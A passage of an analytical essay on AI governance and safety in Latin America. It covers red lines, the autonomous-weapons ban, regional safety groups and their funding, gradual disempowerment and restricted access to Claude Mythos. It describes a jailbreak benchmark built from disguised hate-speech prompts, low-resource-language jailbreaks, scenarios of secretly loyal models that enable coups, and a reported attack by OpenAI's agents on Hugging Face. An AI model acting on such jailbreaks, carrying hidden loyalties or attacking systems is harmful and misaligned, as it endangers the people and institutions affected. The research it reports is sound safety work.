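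To support its concern about sexual deepfakes, the paper cites the "International Security Report (2025, p.64)". This is almost certainly the International AI Safety Report, and a translator has probably been misled again by *seguridad*, which can mean "safety" or "security". The citation shows how the two agendas meet in practice, since the paper uses the world's main scientific review of frontier risk as a source on abuse of women.

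Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that identity fraud in the region grew by 137% during 2024, but the figure comes from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks and benefits when customers worry about fraud.

The fourth part contains seven red lines, uses of AI that the organisations want governments to prohibit whatever the purpose and whoever is responsible:

- lethal autonomous weapons
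- mass biometric surveillance and remote biometric identification in public places
- social scoring
- predictive policing based on profiles
- sorting people by race, gender, beliefs or other protected characteristics from their biometric data
- reading emotions or psychological traits at work, in schools, at borders and in policing
- decisions on credit, jobs, benefits, migration or justice without proper oversight, transparency and a right of appeal

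The second ban would shut down the live facial recognition in Smart Sampa. The seventh and last is a different kind of rule. The stated reason for the bans is that the harm persists whatever safeguards people add, but a bank could make its lending software lawful under the seventh by adding an appeal and a competent human reviewer.

None of the seven red lines covers a model that helps to make a pathogen or copies itself to another computer. A government could still act against such a model under the organisations' wider proposals, which include a power to suspend or withdraw systems that violate rights. As with the researchers' Montevideo declaration, that power would come too late to prevent harm during training. The organisations could close this gap without changing their priorities by adding an eighth red line for systems that people cannot reliably shut down.

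They also want the region to have its own laboratories for testing and certifying AI, so that governments no longer depend on what developers say about their own products. They would like these laboratories to cooperate with the international network of AI safety institutes, whose founding members in 2024 included Kenya but no Latin American country. Brazil would be the obvious place to start. It has announced an AI safety institute, but there is no public evidence that the institute has opened or carried out any tests. Until the region has such a body, officials who want to know whether a frontier model is dangerous will have to rely on its developer or on a foreign institute such as Britain's.

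### The ban on autonomous weapons

Latin American governments have been much bolder about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. In February 2023, a few weeks before the pause letter, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on these weapons in Belén. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted the Belén Communiqué, in which they called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, and insisted on meaningful human control over the use of force.

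Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so it gave up nothing by proposing this. But the list also included countries with large armed forces, such as Brazil and Colombia. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four. Two of Brazil's BRICS partners, Russia and India, voted against it, opposing Latin America on the AI question where the region is most united.

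The case shows that these governments will ask for a ban on an AI technology before it has caused a disaster, and before most of them have any prospect of owning it. An official who accepts precaution here cannot easily dismiss it for frontier models on the grounds that the harm is speculative. She could still argue that several armies were already testing weapons with some autonomy in 2023, and that people could foresee the harm without a theory of superintelligence, since even a simple drone can hunt for vehicles of a certain shape.

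The signatories in Paris stated that their summit, like earlier ones, covered only civilian AI, and the General Assembly set the same limit on its new panel and Dialogue. The meetings where governments discuss AI in general therefore exclude autonomous weapons, the subject on which the region has the clearest common position. When the 18 organisations put these weapons at the top of their red lines, they were asking the Dialogue to go beyond its remit.

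### The precedent of Tlatelolco

Latin American governments have also dealt with a technology that could end civilisation. In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and the following April the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of Latin America. Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat, led the negotiations, for which he later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty opened for signature in February 1967 in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City, and was the first to ban nuclear weapons from a large inhabited region. In the preamble, the governments wrote that such weapons "may even render the whole earth uninhabitable". By the definition used in debates about AI, this is a warning of existential risk, made in a binding treaty 56 years before the extinction statement.

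Three parts of the treaty matter for AI. The members gave up testing, making, acquiring or hosting nuclear weapons, and accepted international inspections. They kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Through an additional protocol, all five officially recognised nuclear powers eventually promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco took a long time to cover the whole region. Argentina and Brazil both ran nuclear programmes that worried their neighbours, and for years maintained that the treaty allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, although a device built for that purpose is hard to tell from a bomb. They brought the treaty fully into force for themselves only in 1994, after agreeing to inspect each other's facilities. Cuba, the last of the 33 members, ratified it in 2002.

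The parallel with AI is imperfect. A Latin American promise not to train frontier models would be easy to make but would protect nobody, because a dangerous model trained in California or Hangzhou can reach Bogotá over the internet. Trained models are also harder to track than enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure, because anyone with access to a model's file can copy it. Inspections would probably have to start with the large clusters of chips that training requires, which are easier to find. The nuclear powers' promise to the region is a better precedent than the ban itself. Latin American governments could ask Washington and Beijing to commit to sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests, or to warning other countries quickly when a system gets out of control.

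Brazil's history also explains why its government may be unreceptive to proposals for AI limits. For three decades, until 1998, Brazil refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them. Brazilian diplomats called that treaty discriminatory. The Treaty of Tlatelolco was easier to defend because every country in its nuclear-weapon-free zone accepted the same prohibition. A limit on frontier AI that let today's leading laboratories keep what they have but stopped everyone else from catching up would remind Brazilian diplomats of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

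## Latin Americans who work on catastrophic AI risk

No Latin American government runs a working AI safety institute, so people in the region who fear an AI catastrophe have mostly organised themselves. Their groups have attracted a few hundred people, many of them students, and most of the training programmes depend on American donors. Members take the global North's warnings about AI seriously, but they disagree about how much of the work should happen in Latin America.

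The fullest overview of the field is an essay that a Brazilian researcher published online in 2026. The researcher used Anthropic's Claude to brainstorm, find organisations and correct the language, and thinks more than a tenth of the text is probably AI-generated, but stands by all of it. The essay is one insider's account. It covers Brazil in much more detail than Mexico or Central America, and it leaves out an active group in Bogotá. The organisations' own pages confirm much of what the researcher writes about Buenos Aires, but funders' records contradict the essay's estimate of how much money the field has received.

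### The groups

| Group | Place and start | Size or output | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) | Argentina, 2024 | Over 250 people in its chat group | Active |
| AI Safety Argentina scholarship (AISAR) | University of Buenos Aires, 2025 | Six scholars in the first round | Second round, for 15 |
| AI Safety Colombia | Bogotá, start date unclear | Research weekend for 33 people | Active, run by volunteers |
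| AI Safety México | Mexico, start date unclear | Research weekends in Mérida and Guadalajara | Active |
| Condor Camp | Brazil, about 2022 | Three camps for Brazilian students | Closed |
| AI Futures Fellowship | ITAM, a university in Mexico City, 2024 | Eight-week programme | Closed |

In its 2026 appeal for donations, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, BAISH says it aims to "reduce x-risks [existential risks] by tapping into the Argentinian talent pool". The group runs courses, monthly events and a workshop where members reproduce recent safety research in code. It says it has helped five people, including its own directors, into full-time jobs in AI safety, and another 20 into fellowships and training elsewhere. These figures are BAISH's own, and it published them to raise money.

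Members have also published research, which, according to the map's author, covers whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, whether AI systems that debate each other help a person judge their answers, and how to make tests for weapons-related abilities more reliable. Much of it began at weekend hackathons. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) describes a slower route into research, a six-month scholarship that pairs master's students and recent graduates with established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires.

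According to the map, no university laboratory in Latin America is devoted to technical AI safety. That may be too strong, because BAISH lists a sister project at the same university, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research, that works on alignment, existential risk and the evaluation of AI systems. It is unclear whether the project has the permanent posts and computing resources of its own that would make it a laboratory. BAISH also helped start the Latin American Network for AI Safety, which keeps a directory of experts in the region.

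Much less is known about the Brazilian groups. AI Safety Brazil covers risks from bias to catastrophe, and CEGIA tries to bring safety into debates about governance, but the map has no figures for either. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales is part of the region's debate but is based in Spain, where it studies global catastrophes for Spanish-speaking countries.

The best-documented single event took place in Bogotá. Gelves (2026), in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, describes a weekend in a rented house that was one of 17 sites in a competition run by the research organisation Apart. He had 179 applicants for about 40 places. Colombian teams won all three prizes reserved for Latin America, and two of those teams worked from the Bogotá house. One of the two built a dataset of drone attacks by illegal armed groups in Colombia, and the other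 studied which steps in a model's reasoning lead to social bias. At least in this case, an event paid for by an AI safety organisation produced work on present harms.

The two closed programmes drew students into the field. In a 2024 funding request, Condor Camp reported that 32% of its alumni had shifted towards careers in AI safety, but only 4% held a position in the field. Its follow-up survey had a 70% response rate, and alumni who had changed direction were probably more likely to reply. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) invited people from all over the world to work on catastrophic and existential risks in Mexico in January and February 2024, so the programme was Latin American mainly by location.

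The map's author reports that both have shut down, but there seems to be no public explanation for either closure. Condor Camp received its largest known grant in 2024, so lack of money alone is a less likely explanation. One of its organisers left that year, but it is unclear whether that was related to the closure.

Some Latin Americans with no obvious connection to these groups have written about the same risks. Their work includes the La Nación essay that called for a world parliament and Gómez's Montevideo article on alignment.

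### Why they think the region should care

BAISH makes the simplest argument, which is that most talented people are "currently not working on this most important problem" and that capable people live all over the world. Condor Camp likewise planned to reduce AI risk by building "a pipeline of talented individuals from the Global South". These are good reasons to recruit in Buenos Aires or Brasília, but they aren't reasons for the recruits to stay there.

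The map's author bases a more regional case on Latin America's exposure to technology it does not control. The author fears that people could perfect AI-made disinformation in the region before using it elsewhere, or that data stolen from poorly protected biological databases could make a pandemic easier to start. The author also sees common ground between dependency theory and gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people may lose influence step by step as AI makes their participation unnecessary.

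AI Safety México wanted students, engineers and policy specialists to work on problems relevant to Mexico and the rest of the global South. Such work can be easier to explain locally than a forecast about distant generations. A Brazilian who worked on Condor Camp wrote in 2023 that many organisers felt uneasy about appealing to future people in countries with urgent problems. They had more success when they pointed out how an unlikely disaster could harm schools, hospitals and the economy, as COVID-19 had.

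The last argument in the regional case, made by the map's author, is that weaker safeguards in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages give attackers an easy way in. The evidence is much stronger for languages with little text online than for Spanish and Portuguese, which have hundreds of millions of speakers. In 2023, for instance, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests more often in Guaraní than in English.

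An attacker can exploit the weakness with a translation program, without living in Paraguay or speaking Guaraní. The weakness therefore concerns everyone, which supports the map's author, but it doesn't make Paraguay a special source of danger. The region is better placed to find and fix the problem because that work needs fluent speakers.

### Whom the models protect

The best-documented safety research in the region is MiJaBench, a test of whether models protect some groups better than others. Brito, Rios and colleagues built it at the Federal University of Goiás in central Brazil and describe it in *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026). They collected hateful statements about 16 groups in English and Portuguese, had a language model rewrite them as disguised requests for more hate speech, and sent the 43,961 prompts to 14 models. Three large models decided by majority vote whether each answer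 was safe, and their verdicts matched those of human checkers about 90% of the time on a sample.

The share of attacks that a single model resisted varied by up to 42%, depending only on whom the prompt targeted. The table shows how many percentage points the average for some groups was above or below the overall average.

| Target of the prompt | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
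| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Indigenous people | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

These groups rank in the same order in both languages, but the gap between Black people and people with disabilities is about 20 points in English and nine in Portuguese. MiJaBench therefore does not show that safeguards are weaker in Portuguese, although the map's author presents it as addressing that problem. Brito and colleagues also took their English and Portuguese statements from different collections, which makes the two languages hard to compare directly.

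Larger models resisted more attacks, but the improvement was uneven across the groups targeted. The largest model that Brito and colleagues tested in the Chinese Qwen family resisted 16% of attacks in English, compared with 2% for the smallest. It resisted 31% of the attacks on Black people, but only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% of those on people with physical disabilities. They conclude that models memorise whom to protect instead of learning what harm is.

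They then trained a small model further on examples of refusals, excluding any about Native Americans. The model still went from resisting 32% of attacks on Native Americans to resisting 73%, which suggests that better training can carry over to groups it doesn't mention. They did not check whether the retrained model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

Brito and colleagues' finding bears on catastrophic risk, although they do not write about extinction and the models they tested are well behind today's best. If a model has learned to refuse familiar kinds of hate speech without learning what makes them harmful, it may also refuse familiar requests for help with a weapon but not unfamiliar ones. This would need separate testing, because safeguards for weapons may work differently.

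### Fit in, build in parallel or reshape

The map sorts the region's work into three approaches. The first is to fit in by joining the North's laboratories, fellowships and think tanks. The second is to build in parallel, as the makers of Latam-GPT have done, in the belief that a region can't shape technology it doesn't possess. The third is to adapt Northern ideas and methods for one's own purposes and send the results back. Its author prefers the third approach and calls it *antropofagia*, or cannibalism.

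The word comes from the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s. Europeans had described how the Tupinambá, a people of the Brazilian coast, ate captured enemies. In his *Manifesto Antropófago* (1928), the poet Oswald de Andrade drew on this practice to argue that Brazilian culture should devour foreign influences instead of copying or rejecting them.

MiJaBench is the author's main example from safety research. The team in Goiás used a Northern method, testing a model with hostile prompts, to examine whom a model protects. They took their Portuguese material from a collection made in Portuguese because hate speech often loses its meaning in translation. By contrast, the author thinks the region's legislators mostly copied European law but left out its rules for frontier models.

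*Antropofagia* is an attractive description of this work but a poor standard for judging it, because almost any adaptation of a foreign idea could qualify. A more informative test is whether research in Goiás or Buenos Aires has led a company in the North to change how it trains or tests a model, and there is no public sign that it has.

So far, Latin Americans who work on catastrophic AI risk have most often fitted into the existing field. The employers and posts that BAISH lists include several organisations in the United States and a research post at Oxford, and the map's author agrees that the region's programmes mostly send people abroad. Gelves writes that Colombia's best technical specialists in AI safety are few and mostly live in other countries. His strongest technical mentors could therefore only join online, and teams told him they needed more in-person help.

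Two readers replied to the map online. One, a Brazilian who has worked on AI's impacts for about three years, found the country's debate so unfocused that it was hard to know where to contribute, and blamed the government's unclear goals. The other, who had looked at options for people in Chile, wrote that many preferred local projects without a strong case for their impact. That reader thought most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union.

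The second reader is probably right about someone who could join a team that tests unreleased models, since no such team exists in Santiago. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to advise Brazilian legislators or test safeguards in Quechua. Someone who moves to San Francisco can also end up making the problem worse. The Brazilian who had worked on Condor Camp reported meeting people who left poorer countries to train in AI safety, then took jobs making models more capable.

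### Who pays

The map's author estimates that Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has spent about $800,000 building up AI safety work in the region, but this figure is too low. Open Philanthropy is the main funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on extinction risk from AI.

| Recipient | Funder | Year | Amount |
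|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp | Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $301,197 |
| Condor Camp | Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $652,465 |
| AI Safety Argentina scholarship | Open Philanthropy | 2025 | $77,000 |
| BAISH | Coefficient Giving | By 2026 | $12,500 |
| BAISH | BlueDot Impact, Kairos and grantmaking.ai | By 2026 | $48,000 |

Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) and *Condor Camp* (2024) record grants totalling $953,662, more than the estimate for the whole region. The two smaller grants bring the total to about $1.04 million, or 96% of the money in the table. Some of it may have been spent outside Latin America, because Condor's organisers had committed $50,000 to a camp in South Africa.

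Not all of the other funders are independent of the largest one. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that gave BAISH $15,000, received $25.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025. If Coefficient Giving's leaders changed their minds about funding work in Latin America, several groups could be in financial trouble within a year. Projects in poorer countries had already slowed down or stopped after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022.

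Money from one foreign source also creates a legitimacy problem. The map's author writes that local institutions are understandably wary of looking like an extension of someone else's agenda. Critics were harsher after the FTX scandal. The Brazilian who had worked on Condor Camp said that professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers that AI safety work was not rigorous and resembled a doomsday cult.

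Foreign money alone does not discredit anyone's argument, since the region's digital-rights groups take it too. But those groups can apply to many more funders than researchers on catastrophic AI risk can, so they are freer to disagree with one of them. Domestic public funding is also possible, since Brazil's science ministry paid for at least part of MiJaBench. However, the ministry was funding a project on digital humans, not a national AI safety program.

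The organisers complain more about time than about influence. Gelves spent about $3,430 on his weekend, or $104 per attendee, nearly all of it from Apart. He concluded that a lack of talent or money had held the group back less than the limited hours he could spare from a full-time job. BAISH has 16 volunteers. Its earlier funding can't be spent on salaries, so its directors have donated money to pay part-time staff. It wants $27,000 to pay one full-time and one part-time organiser for six months. With $45,000, it would also hire someone to lead a planned think tank to advise Argentine politicians. If an American funder pays for that post, critics will have a stronger case than they do against a study group.

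### An institute for safety and opportunities

The most developed plan for a permanent institution comes from people who are much less worried about extinction. In 2025 CEBRI, a foreign-policy think tank in Rio de Janeiro, and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS-Rio) proposed a Brazilian AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. They had reviewed the institutes that other governments set up between the British summit of 2023 and the Paris summit of 2025, and thought these focused too much on danger and too little on what countries could gain from AI.

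Technical experts would lead the institute, adapt existing tests and standards to Brazil, and advise both government and companies. It would have no power to regulate. Brazil already has a standards body, Inmetro, and a data-protection authority, and the planners did not want to duplicate either.

They would prefer that neither the government nor the companies control the institute alone, because a new minister can quickly change the purpose of a body that answers only to the state. Britain, for example, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. CEBRI sets out two options. An independent centre would be harder for one group to capture, but officials would find it difficult to take part formally. A government body with outside partners would make it easier for officials to take part but would struggle to raise money from anyone except the state. CEBRI also took the idea to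 a closed-door workshop in Brasília for government, business, academics and civil society.

The map's author praises the plan as another case of *antropofagia* but disagrees with it about what an institute is for. He or she is mainly concerned with loss of control, and wants an institute with a real budget to study the region's own weak points, including its languages, cybercrime and biological risks. CEBRI and ITS-Rio write that the change of direction in Paris partly reflected a growing concern that talk of existential threats overstates the risks. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack makes it harder to defend putting less emphasis on risk.

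Microsoft partly funded the report by CEBRI and ITS-Rio. Because it sells AI and owns a large stake in OpenAI, Microsoft has good reason to prefer an advisory institute to a regulator. This does not show that Microsoft influenced the design of the proposed institute, since most of the institutes that CEBRI and ITS-Rio reviewed also have no regulatory powers.

The lack of power would matter most before a model's release, when even Britain's institute largely depends on companies' consent to test it. A Brazilian body outside the state would have less to offer companies in return. The separate institute Brazil announced in Paris was to focus on environmental uses of AI, so it might not fill this gap. But an advisory institute could test models already on sale without permission. Brito and colleagues did this from Goiás, and a Brazilian institute could repeat their test on each new model before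 a ministry buys it.

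## Concentrated power as common ground

A ministry that tests a foreign model before buying it will still depend on that model. Advocates of technological sovereignty object to relying on a foreign supplier. Some safety researchers would worry even if the supplier were local, because a machine would be doing work that officials used to do. The Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's safety groups considers these the same worry at different time horizons. They overlap, but a country could solve either problem without solving the other.

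### How people could become unnecessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mostly because they need people to function. If AI removes that need, people lose this protection, even if no machine rebels and every system does what its owner asked.

They begin with the economy. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies mostly make what people want, and people buy it with money they earned by working. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions could lose to a faster, cheaper rival that doesn't. As wages shrank, people would have less influence over what companies make. The decline could start early, since few students will spend six years training for a job they expect a machine to take. For a while people might even be richer than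 today, through welfare payments or shares. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and habits that spread from person to person. A movement that ruins its followers eventually loses them, which limits the damage. AI can already write stories, recommend them and discuss them, so a harmful idea might one day spread without human followers. They cite a mild early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

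States' need for taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has pushed governments to educate people and give them the vote. It also means that a police officer can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run with AI to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil money and can give its citizens less attention. Venezuela, the region's obvious example, is an awkward one because it was among South America's steadier democracies from 1958 until the 1990s, while oil funded much of its budget. Oil money may make a government less dependent on voters without determining what it does.

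Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, people can eat, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A single country can't easily opt out either, because if Uruguay kept people in charge and its neighbours did not, the neighbours might become richer and stronger.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and give no numerical estimate of their own for the risk. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects organised resistance, open conflict and countries that adopt AI at different speeds, any of which could change the outcome. Brazil's campaign against police cameras is an example of such resistance, though the cameras have still reached every state.

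### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster loss of power, in which a few people gain it. Anyone who seizes a government today needs soldiers and civil servants to go along. With AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, a president could replace them with machines that obey one person. Executives could secretly make a model loyal to themselves and have it pass that loyalty on to its successors. A handful of people could also keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model.

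Brazil recently relied on the human check that Davidson and colleagues fear losing, the ability of soldiers to refuse to take part in a coup. In 2025 its Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of plotting to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election. The army and air force commanders at the time testified that they had refused to join him. Replacing soldiers with autonomous drones could weaken this check, because the drones might carry out orders that soldiers would refuse.

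Davidson and colleagues mostly have in mind a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States. They add that the coup's leaders might then gain control over the rest of the world, which is reason enough for Latin Americans to care. Latin Americans also know that a domestic coup can be a foreign intervention, as in Guatemala in 1954, when the CIA organised the overthrow of an elected president.

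Sovereignty critics are closer to Davidson and colleagues than to Kulveit and colleagues. A critic of Google or Anthropic can easily imagine executives with too much power, which is the concern of Davidson and colleagues. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which the executives have lost control as well, and dependency theory does not imply that outcome.

### The view from Oaxaca

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, criticises her field for favouring central control, such as a single leading AI project or licences for training frontier models (Toner, 2025, *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*). But she also warns that advanced AI could close off an open future. A few people might use it to take power and keep it, AI systems might take over, or people might slowly give up control.

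A writer in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, answered Toner in 2026 on Apolitical, a website for public servants. The writer leads an organisation that works with Indigenous and Afro-descendant communities, uses AI daily and does not fear the technology itself. The essay argues that "Concentration is not a scenario to prevent; it is the condition we already inhabit." Mexico uses foreign computers and models, under terms of service that Mexican courts do not oversee. Image generators have been trained on photographs of local weavers' designs, and anyone can now produce a plausible imitation in seconds.

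The writer says no court would recognise a wrong against any individual weaver. That may be too pessimistic, since a 2022 Mexican law protects communities against unauthorised use of their cultural heritage, though it would be hard to enforce against a developer in California.

The writer criticizes Mexico's own government just as harshly. Legislators introduced more than 87 AI bills without passing a general law. In March 2025 the country gave people a right to oppose purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, but the same decree abolished the independent authority that would have enforced it. A ministry that answers to the president took over enforcement. More national control would therefore not automatically give the weavers more control.

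The essay is right about who owns the technology, but the concentration could get much worse. A Mexican agency unhappy with one American supplier can still turn to another, or to an open Chinese model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how such options might disappear. A country or company with a temporary lead could make it permanent, for example by filing patents on an enormous scale or by shaping international rules in its favor. On this account, the concentration that the Oaxaca writer describes could develop into a permanent one.

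Kulveit and colleagues also cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of what a mild form of disempowerment might look like, since their art may be flourishing while they have little influence in the states around them. They treat the present situation of colonised peoples as a model of what could happen to everyone. The weavers of Oaxaca would fit the same description, except that they lost influence to other people rather than to AI.

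### One tax agency, two accounts

According to Modern Diplomacy, the danger for middle-income countries is that they gradually lose policy autonomy as their governments rebuild core functions such as taxation and health around foreign systems. A hypothetical tax agency illustrates how this compares with gradual disempowerment.

In year 1 the agency has 1,000 auditors and rents an American model to suggest which tax returns to check. The model finds more fraud than the auditors do. By year 3 it also drafts the tax bills, and auditors change one in ten. By year 6 they change one in a hundred, partly because the model has improved and partly because each auditor now has four minutes per case. The agency has let 800 auditors retire and stopped training new ones. When a baker in Puebla appeals her bill, a second copy of the model summarises the appeal for an official, who rejects it.

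A sovereignty critic would look first at the contract, which lets a foreign supplier withdraw a model that nobody in the country can inspect. Kulveit and colleagues would look at the 800 missing auditors and at the official with four minutes. Each of the agency's decisions made sense at the time, but together they left no one who could run the system without the machine or tell when the machine was wrong.

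Dependence on a foreign supplier and the replacement of human decision-makers are distinct processes. If the agency ran an open model on state-owned computers, no foreign company could cut it off, but the baker would still face a decision that no official understands. If it had instead hired an American consultancy with 1,000 human auditors, people would still make the decisions, but they would work for a foreign firm. Each process does make the other harder to reverse, because an agency without experienced auditors can't judge a rival supplier's product, and an agency tied to one supplier will find it harder to bring people back.

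The difference also shows up in the money the agency collects. Suppose workers earn 100 and pay 20 in tax, including sales taxes. AI takes over work that paid 30. Employers pay an AI company 12 and keep the other 18 as profit, taxed at 25%. The AI company makes a profit of 6, taxed at the same rate in its home country.

| | Before AI | Foreign AI company | Local AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid by workers | 20 | 14 | 14 |
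| Tax on employers' extra profit | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Tax on the AI company's profit | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total revenue | 20 | 18.5 | 20 |

With a foreign AI supplier, the state loses 7.5% of its revenue just as more people need its help, which is the sovereignty critic's complaint. A local supplier leaves the state's revenue unchanged but creates a rentier problem, because workers now provide 70% of that revenue instead of all of it and the state has less reason to listen to them. Workers' share is slightly higher with a foreign supplier, at 76%. Replacing a foreign supplier with a successful national AI company would therefore solve the first problem and slightly worsen the second. Real effects would depend on whether the displaced workers found other jobs and on how well the country could tax foreign companies.

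### Seven remedies

Most proposed remedies would spread power among more companies or countries, or limit what the leading ones may do. The two aims conflict most over who may have powerful models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the safety argument for restriction, which is that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards.

Neither group has an official position, so the table records what particular people and organisations have argued. "Open weights" means anyone can download the model itself.

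| Remedy | People worried about catastrophe | People worried about sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Split: Toner values open models but wants some precautions before a frontier release; *Superintelligence Strategy* stresses the danger of a single release | Support: Benotti wants to adapt open models; Modern Diplomacy suggests that Brazil invest in them |
| Public computing capacity | Partial support: Davidson and colleagues suggest supporting AI development and chip supply in several countries | Support: Ricaurte and colleagues, Globethics |
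| Antitrust | Split: Davidson and colleagues want several independent developers; Toner reports a common belief that fewer is safer | Unclear: Apolitical's writer objects to five dominant companies but does not propose breaking them up |
| Licensing | Split: a standard proposal in 2023, but Toner found it unworkable at the time | Split: Schapachnik wants testing before release, as with medicines; Apolitical's writer distrusts laws that a weak state can't enforce |
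| Training pause | Split: the Future of Life Institute asked for one; Amodei calls a full pause infeasible | Wary: Massare reported suspicion of Musk's motives |
| Restricted access to dangerous capabilities | Mostly support: Davidson and colleagues want defenders to have hacking abilities first; Toner criticises reliance on non-proliferation | Concern about exclusion: officials in seven countries have had difficulty getting access |
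| Outside auditors | Support: Toner, Davidson and colleagues | Support: Globethics |

Only outside auditors have clear support in both columns, though for different purposes. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for secret loyalties, including in models that a company uses only internally, which requires the developer's cooperation. The Globethics paper mainly calls for checks on systems that people already use.

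Licensing divides both groups because its effects depend so much on who issues the licence. A competent regulator could stop a dangerous model, but the Oaxaca writer fears that vague rules against "narrative manipulation" would do little about deepfakes and give the Mexican government a weapon against its critics.

None of the seven would do much about the 800 missing auditors. To address that problem, Kulveit and colleagues suggest legal duties to keep people in charge of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. Latin American declarations already ask for human oversight, and Benotti raised the idea of taxing AI profits in 2023. The two groups may agree more than either has noticed, though a tax collected only by the US government would do little for people in Córdoba.

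### Who got Mythos

Limits on powerful models may lower the risk of catastrophe, but critics object that they would also lock in the ranking of countries. This objection stopped being theoretical in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release. Exame's *A IA que encontra falhas e invade sistemas em minutos acende alerta* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model had found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

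Anthropic first gave access to the model to its partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme that included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or run critical software. Portfolio's *Kiszivárogtak a részletek a veszélyes AI-modellről* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Reuters report, said that European and British banks might get access within days or weeks. Complaints about exclusion also came from the global North. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have access, both for fair competition and to prevent misuse.

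Five months later, Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) reported that officials in seven Latin American countries, including Brazil, were having difficulty getting access to Mythos. It described a similar situation with an OpenAI project, and neither company responded to the newspaper. These reports name no Latin American partners and do not identify the 40 other organisations. A Brazilian bank or power company could be among them, but no one has publicly confirmed that anyone in the region had access.

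The region still gained something because banks everywhere use many of the same cloud providers, operating systems and software libraries, as Exame points out. When a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used program, a bank in Bogotá can install the repair. But nobody in the programme is likely to examine custom software, such as code that a Latin American tax agency wrote for itself in 1998.

Mythos may also be most dangerous to that code. Britain's AI Security Institute found the model particularly effective against systems that were old, badly configured or missing recent updates, but had too little evidence to judge how it would perform against modern, well-protected ones. A public agency with a small budget is more likely to have these weaker systems. Exame also asks how far the warnings reflect commercial strategy. The officials could not test the model, so they would have had to take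 Anthropic's word even if it exaggerated.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 online post, makes the best case both for restricting access to Mythos and for worrying about that restriction. Similar abilities will probably reach other companies and eventually open models, so holding Mythos back gave defenders time. But it also let one private company decide whose infrastructure mattered and whom to trust, with no agreed criteria. The post predicts that governments will treat access as a matter of sovereignty, and Folha's report suggests that some in Latin America already do.

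The safety argument is also a reason to include countries outside the programme, because a head start helps only those who can use it. If attackers get comparable tools in a year, an excluded country will have to defend itself with whatever repairs others chose to share.

Wider access increases the risk of misuse. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance per year of letting someone misuse it, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 39%. Adding one agency from each of the seven countries raises it to 44%. The increase matters, but most of the risk comes from the organisations that already have access. An agency that used Mythos on Anthropic's computers could not copy it, and the company could watch for misuse and cut off the account.

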